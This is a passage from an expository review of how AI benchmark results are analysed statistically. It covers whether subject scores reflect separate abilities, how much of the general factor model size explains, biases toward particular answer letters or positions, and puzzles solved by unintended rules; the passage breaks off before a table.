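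WILD itself shows some evidence of more than one dimension. Up to three components exceeded what random data would produce, and Krumdick and colleagues used three dimensions to predict scores on unseen tasks. They also excluded models that write out long reasoning from their main analysis. The ADeLe profiles described earlier suggest that such models are stronger in logic than one would expect from their knowledge, so a sample that mixed both kinds of model might have shown a clearer second dimension.

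### Humanity's Last Exam

The most careful study so far of whether subject labels match separate abilities used Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists. The questions fall into eight subject categories, from mathematics to the humanities. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) gave 37 models the benchmark's 513 text-only multiple-choice items. They kept the 29 models with usable answers to at least 95% of the items, and dropped the 85 items that all 29 failed. The models averaged 17% correct on the remaining 428 items.

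Confirmatory factor analysis, the standard tool for testing a proposed set of factors, does not work with so many items and so few models. The team instead calculated four simpler statistics and compared each with its values in simulated data in which one ability governed every answer.

If subjects correspond to separate abilities, the same models should tend to solve the items within a subject. Each item has a list of 29 ones and zeros recording whether each model solved it, and the team used principal component analysis to reduce these lists to three dimensions. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in those dimensions. Chance alone makes items cluster slightly by subject, so this figure needs a comparison. In simulations with a single ability, the labels explained 3.1% of the variance on average and more than 4.2% only one time in twenty. The real figure is well within the range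 expected from a single ability.

The team also subtracted the correlations that a general ability would produce and examined what was left. If the categories corresponded to separate abilities, two chemistry items should still be more closely related than a chemistry item and a history item. The difference was 0.016 standard deviations, and it needed to exceed 0.047 to count as evidence.

Sharma and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately from each of the four subjects with at least 50 items. These estimates correlated between 0.81 and 0.87 with the overall ability. In simulations with a single ability, the lowest of the four correlations averaged 0.82, so the gap between 0.81 and 1 need not indicate a separate mathematical ability. This comparison is weak, however, because the lowest correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 when the team restarted the fitting program from different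 random values.

The remaining statistic is evidence against a single ability. The team ranked the models in each subject and correlated the rankings for all 28 pairs of subjects. The median correlation was 0.43, compared with an expected 0.68, and only 0.6% of the single-ability simulations produced a value that low. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, even after a correction for running four tests.

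A negative result is informative only if the method could have produced a positive one, so Sharma and colleagues also simulated benchmarks that measure two abilities, one for mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering and computing and another for the remaining subjects. The table shows the share of simulations in which each statistic detected the two abilities.

| Correlation between the two abilities | Items cluster by subject | Leftover correlations | Rankings differ by subject | Subject and overall ability differ |
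|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (one ability) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 26% | 13% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 55% | 26% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 72% | 50% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 84% | 80% | 74% |

The clustering of items would probably have revealed separate scientific and humanistic abilities if they correlated 0.8 or less, but could easily have missed them if they correlated 0.9. The study is therefore good evidence against clearly distinct abilities, but hardly any evidence against slightly different ones.

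The low correlation between rankings is hard to reconcile with this. In the simulations, a median of 0.43 was typical of abilities that correlate 0.5 to 0.6, but items would then almost certainly have clustered by subject as well. The way the team simulated the models may explain part of the mismatch. The team drew their abilities from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the real estimates. The middle four-fifths of the real estimates lie within 0.9 units of each other, but a few models, such as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, lie far from the rest. These outliers widen the curve, so the simulated models are less bunched together than most of the real ones and easier to rank consistently. If this explanation is right, the expected value of 0.68 is too high.

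The simulated abilities also corresponded to the subject labels. If models differed in, say, recall and calculation, and every subject required some of each, none of these statistics would reveal these differences.

Sharma and colleagues also asked how precisely the items measure models of different ability. In the two-parameter model, the information that a test provides at ability θ is

I(θ) = Σ a² P(1 − P)

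The sum runs over all items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√I. An item with the median discrimination, 1.49, contributes 0.56 to the sum when a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, but only 0.10 when they are two units apart. Total information peaked at an ability of −0.35, close to the abilities of most models, and fell steeply above 0, where only the two or three strongest models were. Engineering items provided 69% of their information at abilities above 0, but there were only 18 of them.

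This set of items compares the strongest models least precisely, though readers care most about those comparisons. A gap of a few points in one subject between two leading models could easily be noise. Stronger models may solve some of the 85 items that all 29 models failed, and those items would then make comparisons at the top more precise, unless their answer keys are wrong.

### How much of the general factor is model size?

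A large model trained on a lot of text tends to beat a small one at nearly everything, so the general factor might be little more than a measure of size. Kearns examined this using Open LLM Leaderboard scores for 4,395 models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

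Size therefore explains some of the general factor, but much of it remains. Parameter count is a crude measure, because models of the same size may differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training, and some of the remaining 0.48 probably reflects those differences. Krumdick and colleagues note that the 4,395 models are far from independent, since most are adapted from a small set of base models.

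Kearns then built what he calls the structured capabilities model, which separates size from ability:

- Each ability depends on the logarithm of a model's size, plus a part that size does not explain.
- Each task score depends on the abilities, plus an error that belongs to that task.
- The relationship between ability and score is S-shaped. To achieve this, he replaced each score with log((score − c)/(1 − score)), where c is the score that guessing would produce.

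In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance and another explained 16%. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the structured model removes a dominant factor that had been a proxy for size.

His own comparisons suggest that the dominant factor broke up because he transformed the scores, not because he included size. When he fitted a version with the transformed scores but no information about size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance. The transformation stretches out differences near the guessing level and near 100%, where raw scores bunch together. The three factors in the structured model also still track size fairly closely (R² between 0.38 and 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Factors can also rotate, as the unnamed dimensions in IRTNet did,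 so how the variance divides among them is partly a matter of convention.

The structured model predicted scores on held-out tasks somewhat better than a method based on principal components. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47, and it was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from one task, temporal sequences. Separating size from ability is sensible, but these results don't yet show that it reveals different abilities.

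### Two planning abilities?

Some of the strongest claims for separate abilities concern planning. ACPBench-Hard is a benchmark of planning puzzles about how actions change a small world, such as a network of trucks and planes that deliver packages. It has eight tasks with 130 items each. In some tasks the model only has to consider the next step, for example to list every action that is possible now. In others it has to consider every state the world could reach, for example to find an action that can never become possible.

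Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, ran 11 models from three families on these items. Each model answered directly, after writing out its reasoning, and, where the set-up worked, with files for keeping notes. Treating each combination of model and condition as a separate test-taker gives 30. The team found that a model with two abilities fitted the results best:

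P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Rasch model, and each item has a difficulty for each ability. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If a model has a 90% chance of meeting one demand and a 30% chance of meeting the other, it solves the item 27% of the time, and improving on the easier demand can't raise that above 30%.

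The team called the two abilities operational reasoning, which covers single steps, and structural enumeration, which covers what is possible overall. Larger models were much better at operational reasoning, and so were models that wrote out their reasoning. Structural enumeration hardly improved with size, and estimates of it were somewhat lower when models reasoned in writing or kept notes. If this is right, a single planning score hides that only one of the two abilities is improving.

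The statistical evidence for two abilities is weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues compared the one-ability and two-ability models using AIC and BIC, which both measure how badly a model fits and add a penalty for each quantity it estimates. The two-ability model estimates 1,089 more quantities and reduces the misfit by about 2,444. AIC's penalty is 2 points per quantity, so the two-ability model scores better by 266 points. BIC's penalty per quantity is the logarithm of the sample size. The published BIC values correspond to a sample of 9, which puts the two-ability model ahead by 52 points. With 30 test-takers, the one-ability model would be ahead by about 1,260.

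The team also hid some answers and predicted them from the rest, a test that doesn't depend on a penalty. Here the second ability did help, raising the typical probability given to the answer that occurred from 70% to 72%.

But the rival models were weak. The one-ability model assumed that all items discriminate equally, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected on every safety benchmark they tested. Another model let strength in one ability offset weakness in the other, but its formula simply adds the two abilities. Only the sum affects the prediction for any item, so this is in effect the one-ability model again. A proper version would let the relative weight of the two abilities vary from item to item.

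If structural enumeration barely differs between test-takers, the second part of the formula is nearly constant for each item and acts as a ceiling on that item's success rate. A one-ability model can also include such ceilings, as the four-parameter version in *Lost in Benchmarks?* does. Comparing the formula with such a model would show whether the data require a second ability or only ceilings.

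The lack of improvement may also have a simpler explanation. The hardest task for structural enumeration asks for an action that can never become possible, and models were right only about 3% of the time. When almost every model fails almost every item, the results can't show much about which models are better. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the hardest quarter of their items, and also that models larger than the ones they tested, which have at most 27 billion parameters, might behave differently.

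The team's better evidence comes from experiments on single models. On items about whether facts can ever become true, they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, correct list of the reachable facts, but not the answer. Accuracy rose from 55% to 70%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a list altered to support a wrong answer reduced accuracy by 23 points. Gemma-4-12B also improved with the full list. When the team added these runs to the statistical model, its estimates of structural enumeration rose, while its estimates of operational reasoning stayed about the same.

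This shows that working out what is reachable was an obstacle for both models on that task. It is less clear that the same obstacle explains performance on the other tasks in the group. For Qwen3.5-27B, a full list left accuracy about the same on items that ask for a fact that must hold at some point in every successful plan (52%, compared with 54% without the list). A general method in which the model reviewed its own failures raised accuracy to 65%. Results from eleven models in three conditions can show that planning tasks don't all improve together, but they can't establish that exactly two abilities explain the pattern.

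### Factors that cut across subjects

Models may have several abilities even if none of them matches a subject. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports a factor analysis of MMLU-Pro that supports this. The OpenEval team kept four factors and gave GPT-5 the 100 items with the largest loadings on each. GPT-5 suggested a description for each factor, which the team then revised:

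- formal, quantitative modelling in several steps
- recall of specialised facts, with simple reasoning
- understanding and explaining concepts
- applying knowledge to particular cases

A score for economics would combine the recall factor with the factor for applying knowledge. A question about the Federal Reserve's instruments of control is typical of the recall factor, while one about how a price cut could reduce demand is typical of the factor for applying knowledge.

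The team checked its descriptions against two other benchmarks, GPQA and Omni-MATH (a set of olympiad mathematics problems). It expected the quantitative factor to correlate with high scores on both, and the factor for applying knowledge to correlate more strongly with GPQA than with Omni-MATH. The results broadly agreed, and the recall and concept factors had weaker correlations with both benchmarks. The check somewhat supports the distinction between calculation and recall, but provides little support for the exact descriptions. Another rotation would have given different lists of 100 items, and GPT-5 would presumably have described those too. The team treats the findings as descriptive rather than definitive.

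This result is compatible with the one from Humanity's Last Exam. Sharma and colleagues tested whether items cluster by subject, and factors like these would not produce such clusters.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that the largest component of models' scores on whole benchmarks reflected general capability. The second component separated models that are relatively good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first group, hence the title.

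### Differences between models and mechanisms within them

Epoch AI's result probably arose because Claude's developer put more effort into agents than into images, and its models share that history. A mechanism inside Claude that helps with agent work and hinders vision is a less likely explanation. The dimension is a real difference between models, but it needn't correspond to anything inside one of them.

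Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a factor model of differences between people does not by itself describe the processes within any one person. Claims about those processes need separate evidence.

Language models can show a strong general factor even when the skills tested are separate. Suppose that arithmetic and reading rely on separate mechanisms, but both improve with model size, which accounts for three-quarters of the variance in each. Across all models, the two skills will correlate 0.75, and a factor analysis will find a strong general factor. Among models of the same size, they will not correlate at all, so someone choosing between two models of similar size would learn nothing about one skill from the other.

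A mechanism can also exist without producing a factor. If every model in the sample could add perfectly, addition scores would not vary, so factor analysis would not detect the ability to add.

Huang and colleagues looked inside a model for their two planning abilities, operational reasoning and structural enumeration. In one layer of Qwen3.5-27B, they measured how closely each of 5,120 neurons tracked the items' difficulty for each ability. They counted a neuron as selective for whichever difficulty it tracked more closely, so no neuron could be selective for both. The 50 most selective neurons for one ability therefore could not overlap with the 50 most selective for the other, yet they present the lack of overlap as evidence that the abilities are partly separate.

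Changing a model is more informative than looking for correlations within it. If training on deduction puzzles improves a model's arithmetic as much as its deduction, the two probably share something. If only deduction improves, they are at least partly separate in that model, even if they correlate strongly across all models. Giving Qwen3.5-27B the list of reachable facts was a similar experiment, although it changed the task rather than the model's abilities.

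### When is a category score worth reporting?

Most readers of a benchmark want to know whether its mathematics score indicates a model's mathematical ability better than the total score does. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed using this comparison to decide whether an exam should report a category score.

It may seem obvious that the category score would win. But the total covers many more items, so luck affects it less. The outcome depends on the reliability of each score, which is the share of its variance across test-takers that is not due to chance. It also depends on r, the correlation that the category and the total would have if neither contained any chance error. The category score is the better guide if

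reliability of the category score > r² × reliability of the total

Sharma and colleagues' 428 items had a reliability of 0.96. If the items in each subject are about as informative as the rest, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of the reliability of a smaller set.

| Subject | Items | Estimated reliability | Subject score is the better guide if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|
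| Mathematics | 78 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Physics | 26 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Engineering | 18 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Suppose mathematics belongs to one of two abilities that correlate 0.7 and count equally towards the total. Then r is √((1 + 0.7)/2), or 0.92, so the mathematics score and the total would be about equally good guides. Abilities this distinct showed up as clusters in 97% of the simulations, but the real data showed no such clusters. So for these three subjects, the total is probably at least as good a guide as the subject's own score. The syntax score in AraLingBench, which has 30 items and varies little between models, would very likely fail the same test.

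Whether the category score or the total score is the better guide depends partly on the number of items. The full Humanity's Last Exam has roughly 1,000 mathematics items, about 41% of the exam. If those were as informative as the multiple-choice items, the mathematics score would be the better guide even at r = 0.99. Mathematics may therefore pass Haberman's test only because there are enough items to measure a very small difference, so passing doesn't show that it is a separate ability. A weighted average of the category and total scores usually predicts better than either alone, with more weight on the category score as its reliability increases.

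## Can a pattern come from the form of the answer instead of the reasoning?

Web of Lies is a logic task in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Each item describes a chain of people who comment on one another's honesty, for example: "Ana tells the truth. Ben says Ana lies. Cleo says Ben lies. Does Cleo tell the truth?" Ben's statement is false, so he is a liar. Cleo is right about him, so the answer is "Yes". The task has 250 items, and Luo and colleagues give the results of three models on them:

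| Model | "Yes" items right | "No" items right | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 | 49% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 | 51% |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 | 92% |

The records don't include the models' answers, but always answering "Yes" would produce exactly BgGPT's row, and always answering "No" would produce Hebrew-Gemma's.

Both models score about 50% on the whole task, which is what guessing would give, so few readers would credit them with any skill. But an unlucky way of sorting the items can make one of them appear skilled. The answer to each puzzle is "Yes" if the word "lies" occurs an even number of times and "No" if it occurs an odd number of times. An analyst studying how models cope with denials might well sort the items by that number. She would find that BgGPT solves every chain with two denials and fails every chain with one, and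 might conclude that it has a special ability to handle double denials. Her categories would be sensible, she could have chosen them before seeing any results, and testing more items would only make her more confident in that conclusion.

Less extreme cases are harder to notice. A model that always answers "Yes" scores 70% in a category where 70% of the correct answers are "Yes" and 40% in one where 40% are. This looks like a 30-point difference in skill.

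A simple calculation separates the two influences, under a strong assumption. Suppose a model truly solves a share s of the items, whatever their answer, and on the rest says "Yes" with probability g. Then

- accuracy on "Yes" items = s + (1 − s)g
- accuracy on "No" items = s + (1 − s)(1 − g)

The two add up to 1 + s, so s is their sum minus 1. This gives s = 0 for BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma, and s = 0.91 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.83 for calme.

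### A map made from right and wrong answers

Luo and colleagues did not start by looking for answer preferences. They fitted the kind of map described earlier, known as a latent space item response model, to the results of 1,348 AI models on BBH's 5,761 items and then examined which items ended up close together. The formula adds one term to the Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b − d))

The new term, d, is the distance between the AI model and the item on the map. If ability exceeds difficulty by 2 units, the chance of a right answer is 73% at a distance of 1 and 27% at a distance of 3.

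The fitting program searches for the positions that best account for the right and wrong answers, without access to item texts, task names or answer keys. Items end up near each other when mostly the same AI models do unexpectedly well on them. The kind of rotation that made IRTNet's dimensions unstable isn't a problem here because only distances matter.

Items from one task often formed two separate clusters. In Navigation, which asks whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, one cluster held the 145 items with the answer "No" and the other the 105 with the answer "Yes". To measure this, Luo and colleagues took each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and counted how many had the same correct answer. They called the result alignment:

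alignment = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

They estimated the chance share by shuffling the correct answers among each task's items 200 times. An alignment of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means all neighbours have the same answer. For Yes/No items it was 0.96. About half of the neighbours would agree by chance, so about 98% actually did.

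The team then added preferences for particular answers to the formula. In one version, each AI model got an adjustment for each correct answer, such as "Yes" or "C", which raised or lowered its chance of being right on every item with that answer. In another, the adjustment could differ between tasks.

| Correct answers | Items | Alignment, original map | With one adjustment per answer | With one per task and answer |
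|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | 937 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| True/False | 250 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Valid/Invalid | 250 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Letters | 4,074 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Numbers | 250 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Most of the clustering disappeared once the formula allowed for such adjustments. The pattern was weaker for lettered options than for two-way answers, but it was still large for some models. Two versions of Mistral 7B had similar scores on Ruin Names, a task that involves choosing a funny misspelling of a name. They got 109 and 113 items right out of 250, but one was about 30 points better on items whose answer was A, and the other was about 35 points better on items whose answer was C.

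A model may do better on items with one correct answer than on items with another because the items require different reasoning, rather than because it has a habit of favoring that answer. For instance, showing that an argument is valid requires deriving the conclusion, while a single counterexample is enough to show that it is invalid, and a model could be better at one than the other. To separate these explanations, one has to change the form of the answer while keeping the question the same.

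### Scoring the letter or the text

Evaluators often compute the probability that a model gives to each possible answer and count the most probable one as its choice, instead of having the model write a reply. If the question is which of four animals is a mammal, they can compare the probabilities of the labels "(A)", "(B)", "(C)" and "(D)", or of the texts "great white shark", "bottlenose dolphin", "rainbow trout" and "common octopus". The prompt can be the same in both cases.

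Luo and colleagues tried both methods with 18 models on 2,399 items from four benchmarks. On items with at least three options, scoring the letters instead of the texts raised alignment by 0.09, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.13. Printing the letters in the prompt while still scoring the texts did not raise alignment. The questions were the same, so at least some of the clustering came from how the evaluators read off the answer.

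The increase is small, though, and less certain than the interval suggests. It falls to 0.06 without one very small model, SmolLM2-360M, and the interval treats the fitted maps as exact. The two methods also differ in more than the use of letters, because scoring by text favors short options. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a four-part answer with a 50% chance for each part has a total probability of about 6%, lower than a one-word answer at 10%. Luo and colleagues did not correct for length.

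They also reassigned the letters while keeping the options' wording and order. The models chose the same option as before in 57% of cases and the same letter in only 19%, so a fixed preference for a letter can't explain most of their choices. Because the order didn't change, the test can't show whether the models chose an option for its content or for its position in the list.

### Why two ranks moved by hundreds of places

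Luo and colleagues used the adjustments to compute two scores for each AI model, one that includes its average adjustment and one that leaves it out. The totals of the Phi and DeepSeek variants compared earlier differ by only 14 items, but leaving out the adjustments dropped Phi from 396th to 814th place among the 1,348 models and raised DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. Most models moved much less, with a median change of 61 places.

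How far each model moves in the second ranking depends on a convention, so the ranking is not a direct measure of what the models could do without their answer habits. Raising all of a model's adjustments by 1 and lowering its ability by 1 would leave every prediction the same, so the analyst has to decide where zero is. Luo and colleagues made each model's adjustments add up to zero across the 41 different answers in BBH, with equal weight for each answer. Seventeen of the 41 are numbers from Object Counting, a task with only 250 items, so the convention gives that task far more weight than its share of the items. DeepSeek is much better than Phi at Object Counting, and part of DeepSeek's rise may therefore reflect its skill at counting.

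If the adjustments instead added up to zero across the 5,761 items, every model's average adjustment would be zero, and leaving it out would not change any model's rank. With separate adjustments for each task and answer, the two models ranked 615th and 229th, still far apart but much closer than before. The study gives good evidence that models do better on some correct answers than on others, but it does not establish how good Phi or DeepSeek would be without that unevenness.

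### The animal in the answer

The clearest case concerns a test of deduction. Task 15 of bAbI, a set of simple reading and reasoning exercises, gives facts such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf" and asks what Emily is afraid of. The answer is always a sheep, a mouse, a cat or a wolf. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports a factor analysis of models' results on about 1,000 of these items, followed by a clustering of items that depend on the factors in similar ways. Three clusters emerged:

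- 240 items, all with the answer "sheep"
- 225 with the answer "mouse", 221 with "cat" and 6 with "wolf"
- 326 with the answer "wolf" and 3 with "cat"

Only nine items are out of place. The deduction is the same whichever animal is the answer, so differences in deductive ability should not produce this pattern. The OpenEval team suggests that models differ in which animals they tend to name, perhaps because common sense makes "wolf" a natural answer to a question about fear. Such a preference depends on the word's meaning, so shuffling the options or changing their letters would not remove it.

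A model's preference for one answer can also hide its ability. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, converted several tests, including 12 bAbI tasks, into yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer. The 12 models they tested leaned moderately towards "No". Llama-3.1-8B scored 59% on the bAbI questions, and their measure of bias implies that it gave the same answer to about 91% of them. A model that does this on a balanced test can score at most 59%, so Llama must have been right nearly every time it gave the other answer.

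Bhatt and Ivanova corrected for the preference by measuring the average log-probability of "Yes" and of "No" over 100 balanced questions and subtracting those averages before comparing the two answers. This raised Llama's accuracy to about 88%. Llama could already tell the two kinds of question apart, but it gave the less favoured answer only when the evidence for it was unusually strong. The calculation used for Web of Lies would understate this ability. Llama got about 100% on one kind of item and 18% on the other, so s would be only 0.18. The calculation assumes that a model either solves an item or knows nothing about it, but Llama had partial evidence and a badly placed threshold.

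### A model that always says yes

*SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models recognise when a calculation has an easy shortcut. For example, 98 × 34 is 100 × 34 minus 2 × 34. In one part of the study, models had to say whether mental arithmetic or a clever observation would be significantly faster than computing step by step. Some items had such a shortcut, and matched controls were supposed to have none. The last column of the table applies the calculation from Web of Lies.

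| Model | All 251 items, % right | Shortcut items | Controls | Sum of the two − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65 | 89 | 16 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 98 | 0 | −2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 64 | 97 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 83 | 21 | 4 |

GPT-4o-mini said yes to every item. Its score of 66%, the highest of the five models, looks better than chance only because about two-thirds of the items had the answer "yes". Llama, which said no most often, scored lowest. With this many items, a value of 5 in the last column could easily be due to chance, so none of the models clearly distinguished the two kinds of item.

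Zhuang and colleagues think the models' own reasoning can lead them to see a shortcut anywhere. But the prompt asked for the answer first and a one-sentence reason afterwards, so the written reason can't have led to the answer. The prompt's wording may also have encouraged the models to agree. Some "yes" answers are also defensible. For example, one of the sample controls is 47 × 40, which many people would solve by multiplying 47 by 4 and adding a zero. Asking the opposite question, whether an item needs full computation, would help show whether the models simply tend to agree.

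The failure did not extend to every judgement about shortcuts. When GPT-4.1-mini had to classify a finished solution as a shortcut or a computation, it was right on 91% of the shortcuts and 92% of the computations, which it could not have achieved by always giving the same answer.

The controls revealed the problem because their correct answer was the opposite one. When both versions in a matched pair have the same answer, as in Pashby's kinship problems, a constant preference for one answer affects them equally. The preference therefore cannot create a gap between the versions, but such pairs also can't reveal it.

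### How much do answer preferences explain?

A model that always gives the same answer cannot score higher than the share of items for which that answer is correct. BBH's adjective-order task offers two sentences per item, so DeepSeek's 56% there could be little more than guessing with a preference for one option. Phi's 92% is too high for that, so Phi must have distinguished the sentences in some way.

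The earlier test on hidden results already accounted for task and correct answer, and the map still improved predictions slightly. Some differences between models within a task must therefore come from something else, although the improvement doesn't show what.

Removing answer effects statistically does not reproduce the results of another scoring method either. Luo and colleagues ranked 17 models by letter scoring and again by text scoring without letters, and the two rankings correlated at 0.98. After they estimated the models' letter effects and left them out of the scores, the correlation fell to 0.88, and the average difference in rank rose from 0.6 to 1.8 places. Text scoring is an imperfect standard because it favors short options, but the correction moved the ranking away from the text-scoring ranking it might have been expected to recover. The original rankings were also so similar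 that there was little to correct.

The position of the right answer also affects some models much more than others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question in position A, then in B, C and D. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered directly after seeing five examples, its accuracy differed by 56.9 percentage points between its best and worst positions. The gap was 15.3 points without the examples and 5.1 with a request to think step by step. For GPT-5.2, the gap was between 2 and 8 points under all four kinds of prompt tested. Position had nearly no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 when it reasoned at length before answering.

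Large models are less stable in languages other than English. Even with step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 3.6 in English, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic, compared with 2.9 in English. A comparison of reasoning skills across languages could therefore reflect differences in position preference.

Results on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, also suggest that strong reasoning models choose answers by their content rather than their position. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the answer options of 1,037 questions. GPT-5 got three questions right only in the original order and two only in the new one. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from wrong to right on 158 questions and from right to wrong on 150, so its accuracy hardly changed. Ku attributes these changes to randomness, which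 fits the finding that the same model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of questions.

Writing out reasoning does not protect a model from every such pattern. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built a test of 1,000 questions made of random words, with an arbitrary option marked as correct, so models should score 25%. The prompt also included five solved examples, and in most runs the correct option was in the same position in the examples and the test questions. Some models scored above 95%, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS referred to the examples' answers in its reasoning. Because the questions offered nothing else to reason about, the result shows that models can exploit such a pattern, but not whether they rely on it when a question makes sense.

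Answer preferences are a strong candidate explanation for a pattern when a small model answers immediately, when the answer is a single word or letter, or when the evaluator compares probabilities. They are a weaker candidate when a large model reasons at length about English questions.

### What evaluators can do about it

The easiest precaution is a balanced answer key, in which each answer is correct equally often. The key has to be balanced within every category the analyst compares. Web of Lies is almost perfectly balanced overall, but sorting its items by the number of denials produces categories in which every item has the same answer. People who use language models to write questions should check the key especially carefully. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Llama models tended to put the correct answer under A in two of three question-writing tasks,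 and that nearly all the models tested used D too rarely. A test-taker that tends to choose A would score higher on a test where A is correct too often.

Balancing the correct answers across the options keeps a model that always gives the same answer from scoring high, but it doesn't reveal the model's preference for that answer. To detect the preference, evaluators can report accuracy separately for each correct answer, as in the tables for Web of Lies and SenseMath. They can calculate this from the item-level results and the answer key without running the model again. A category of thirty four-option questions has only seven or eight questions for each correct letter, so evaluators would have to pool categories this small to measure a preference.

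It also helps to publish which options the model chose, not just whether it was right. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions about research papers had an unremarkable accuracy of 84%, but over 50 questions it had chosen A and B 8 times each, C 12 times and D 22 times. Because D was always last, the counts could not show whether the system preferred the letter D or the last position. The developers asked each question three times with the options in different orders and took a majority vote. Accuracy on a separate set rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but the increase came from only two changed answers.

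Shuffling the options is useful only if the evaluator looks beyond average accuracy. A model that always picks A scores 20% on a balanced five-option test before and after a shuffle, so an unchanged average does not rule out a preference for one letter. Ku also checked how often each model chose each letter and found no significant imbalance, which makes the LSAT result more convincing. Li and colleagues put the correct answer in every position in turn, which is even more informative but multiplies the number of runs by the number of options.

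Finally, evaluators can score the same items in several ways. Nowak and colleagues replaced the option letters with identical dashes, had the model write out its chosen answer in full, and used a text-comparison program to match it to the most similar option. Across several benchmarks, moving the correct answers then changed accuracy about a third as much as it had with lettered options, and average accuracy fell only slightly. On the nonsense questions, several models fell to close to 25% accuracy, though some still scored about 50%.

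Correcting the probabilities, as Bhatt and Ivanova did, takes less work, but the correction has to be estimated again for each setting. A correction estimated on one dataset kept at least 80% of its benefit on another dataset in only 22% of cases, and on another model or prompt format in about 10% of cases. Correcting the probabilities also made almost no difference to Llama's accuracy on four-option MMLU questions, where its preferences were much weaker.

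If the methods disagree, which one to use depends on the claim. Someone who will use a model for yes/no decisions needs to know how it performs with its preference intact, because users will encounter that preference too. To claim that the model is good at deduction, however, one has to show that the result holds when the form of the answer changes.

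## When does a model answer correctly without the intended skill?

Relabelling and shuffling the options can show that a model chose an answer for its content, but the model may still have used that content in a way the test's author did not intend. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases by asking models to state the rule behind each answer.

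They used ConceptARC, a benchmark of 480 puzzles on 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler benchmark modelled on ARC, which is meant to measure humanlike abstract reasoning.

The experiment tested three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model received every puzzle once as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 in place of each colour, and once as an image. Each time, it had to return a rule and a finished grid. The human results came from an earlier study, in which online participants saw the puzzles as pictures and described their rules.

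### One puzzle and its rival rules

In one puzzle the input is a single row of coloured squares and the answer is one square. A human solver's rule was to take the colour in the middle, and o3 gave the same rule. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by their digits and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. That rule fits all the demonstrations, and it gave the right answer. These made-up rows show how the two rules can agree and when they come apart:

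| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 4 2 7 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 1 8 | 1 | 5 |

The digits are arbitrary labels. Swapping 1 and 5 turns the first row into the third. A person looking at coloured squares would see the same puzzle in different colours, but Claude's rule would now give the wrong answer.

Beger and colleagues sorted the rules into three classes. The rule about the middle is "correct-intended". Claude's rule is "correct-unintended" because it fits the demonstrations but misses the intended concept. A rule that does not fit the demonstrations is incorrect.

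In another puzzle, the solver must delete the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour digit, and delete the first two. This rule also fits the demonstrations, but it produced the wrong grid on the test. A test grid can therefore expose a shortcut if the shortcut and the intended rule happen to give different answers for it.

### How often right grids came with other rules

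The table covers the runs in which the models received text and could write and run Python programs. The last four columns divide up only the correct grids.

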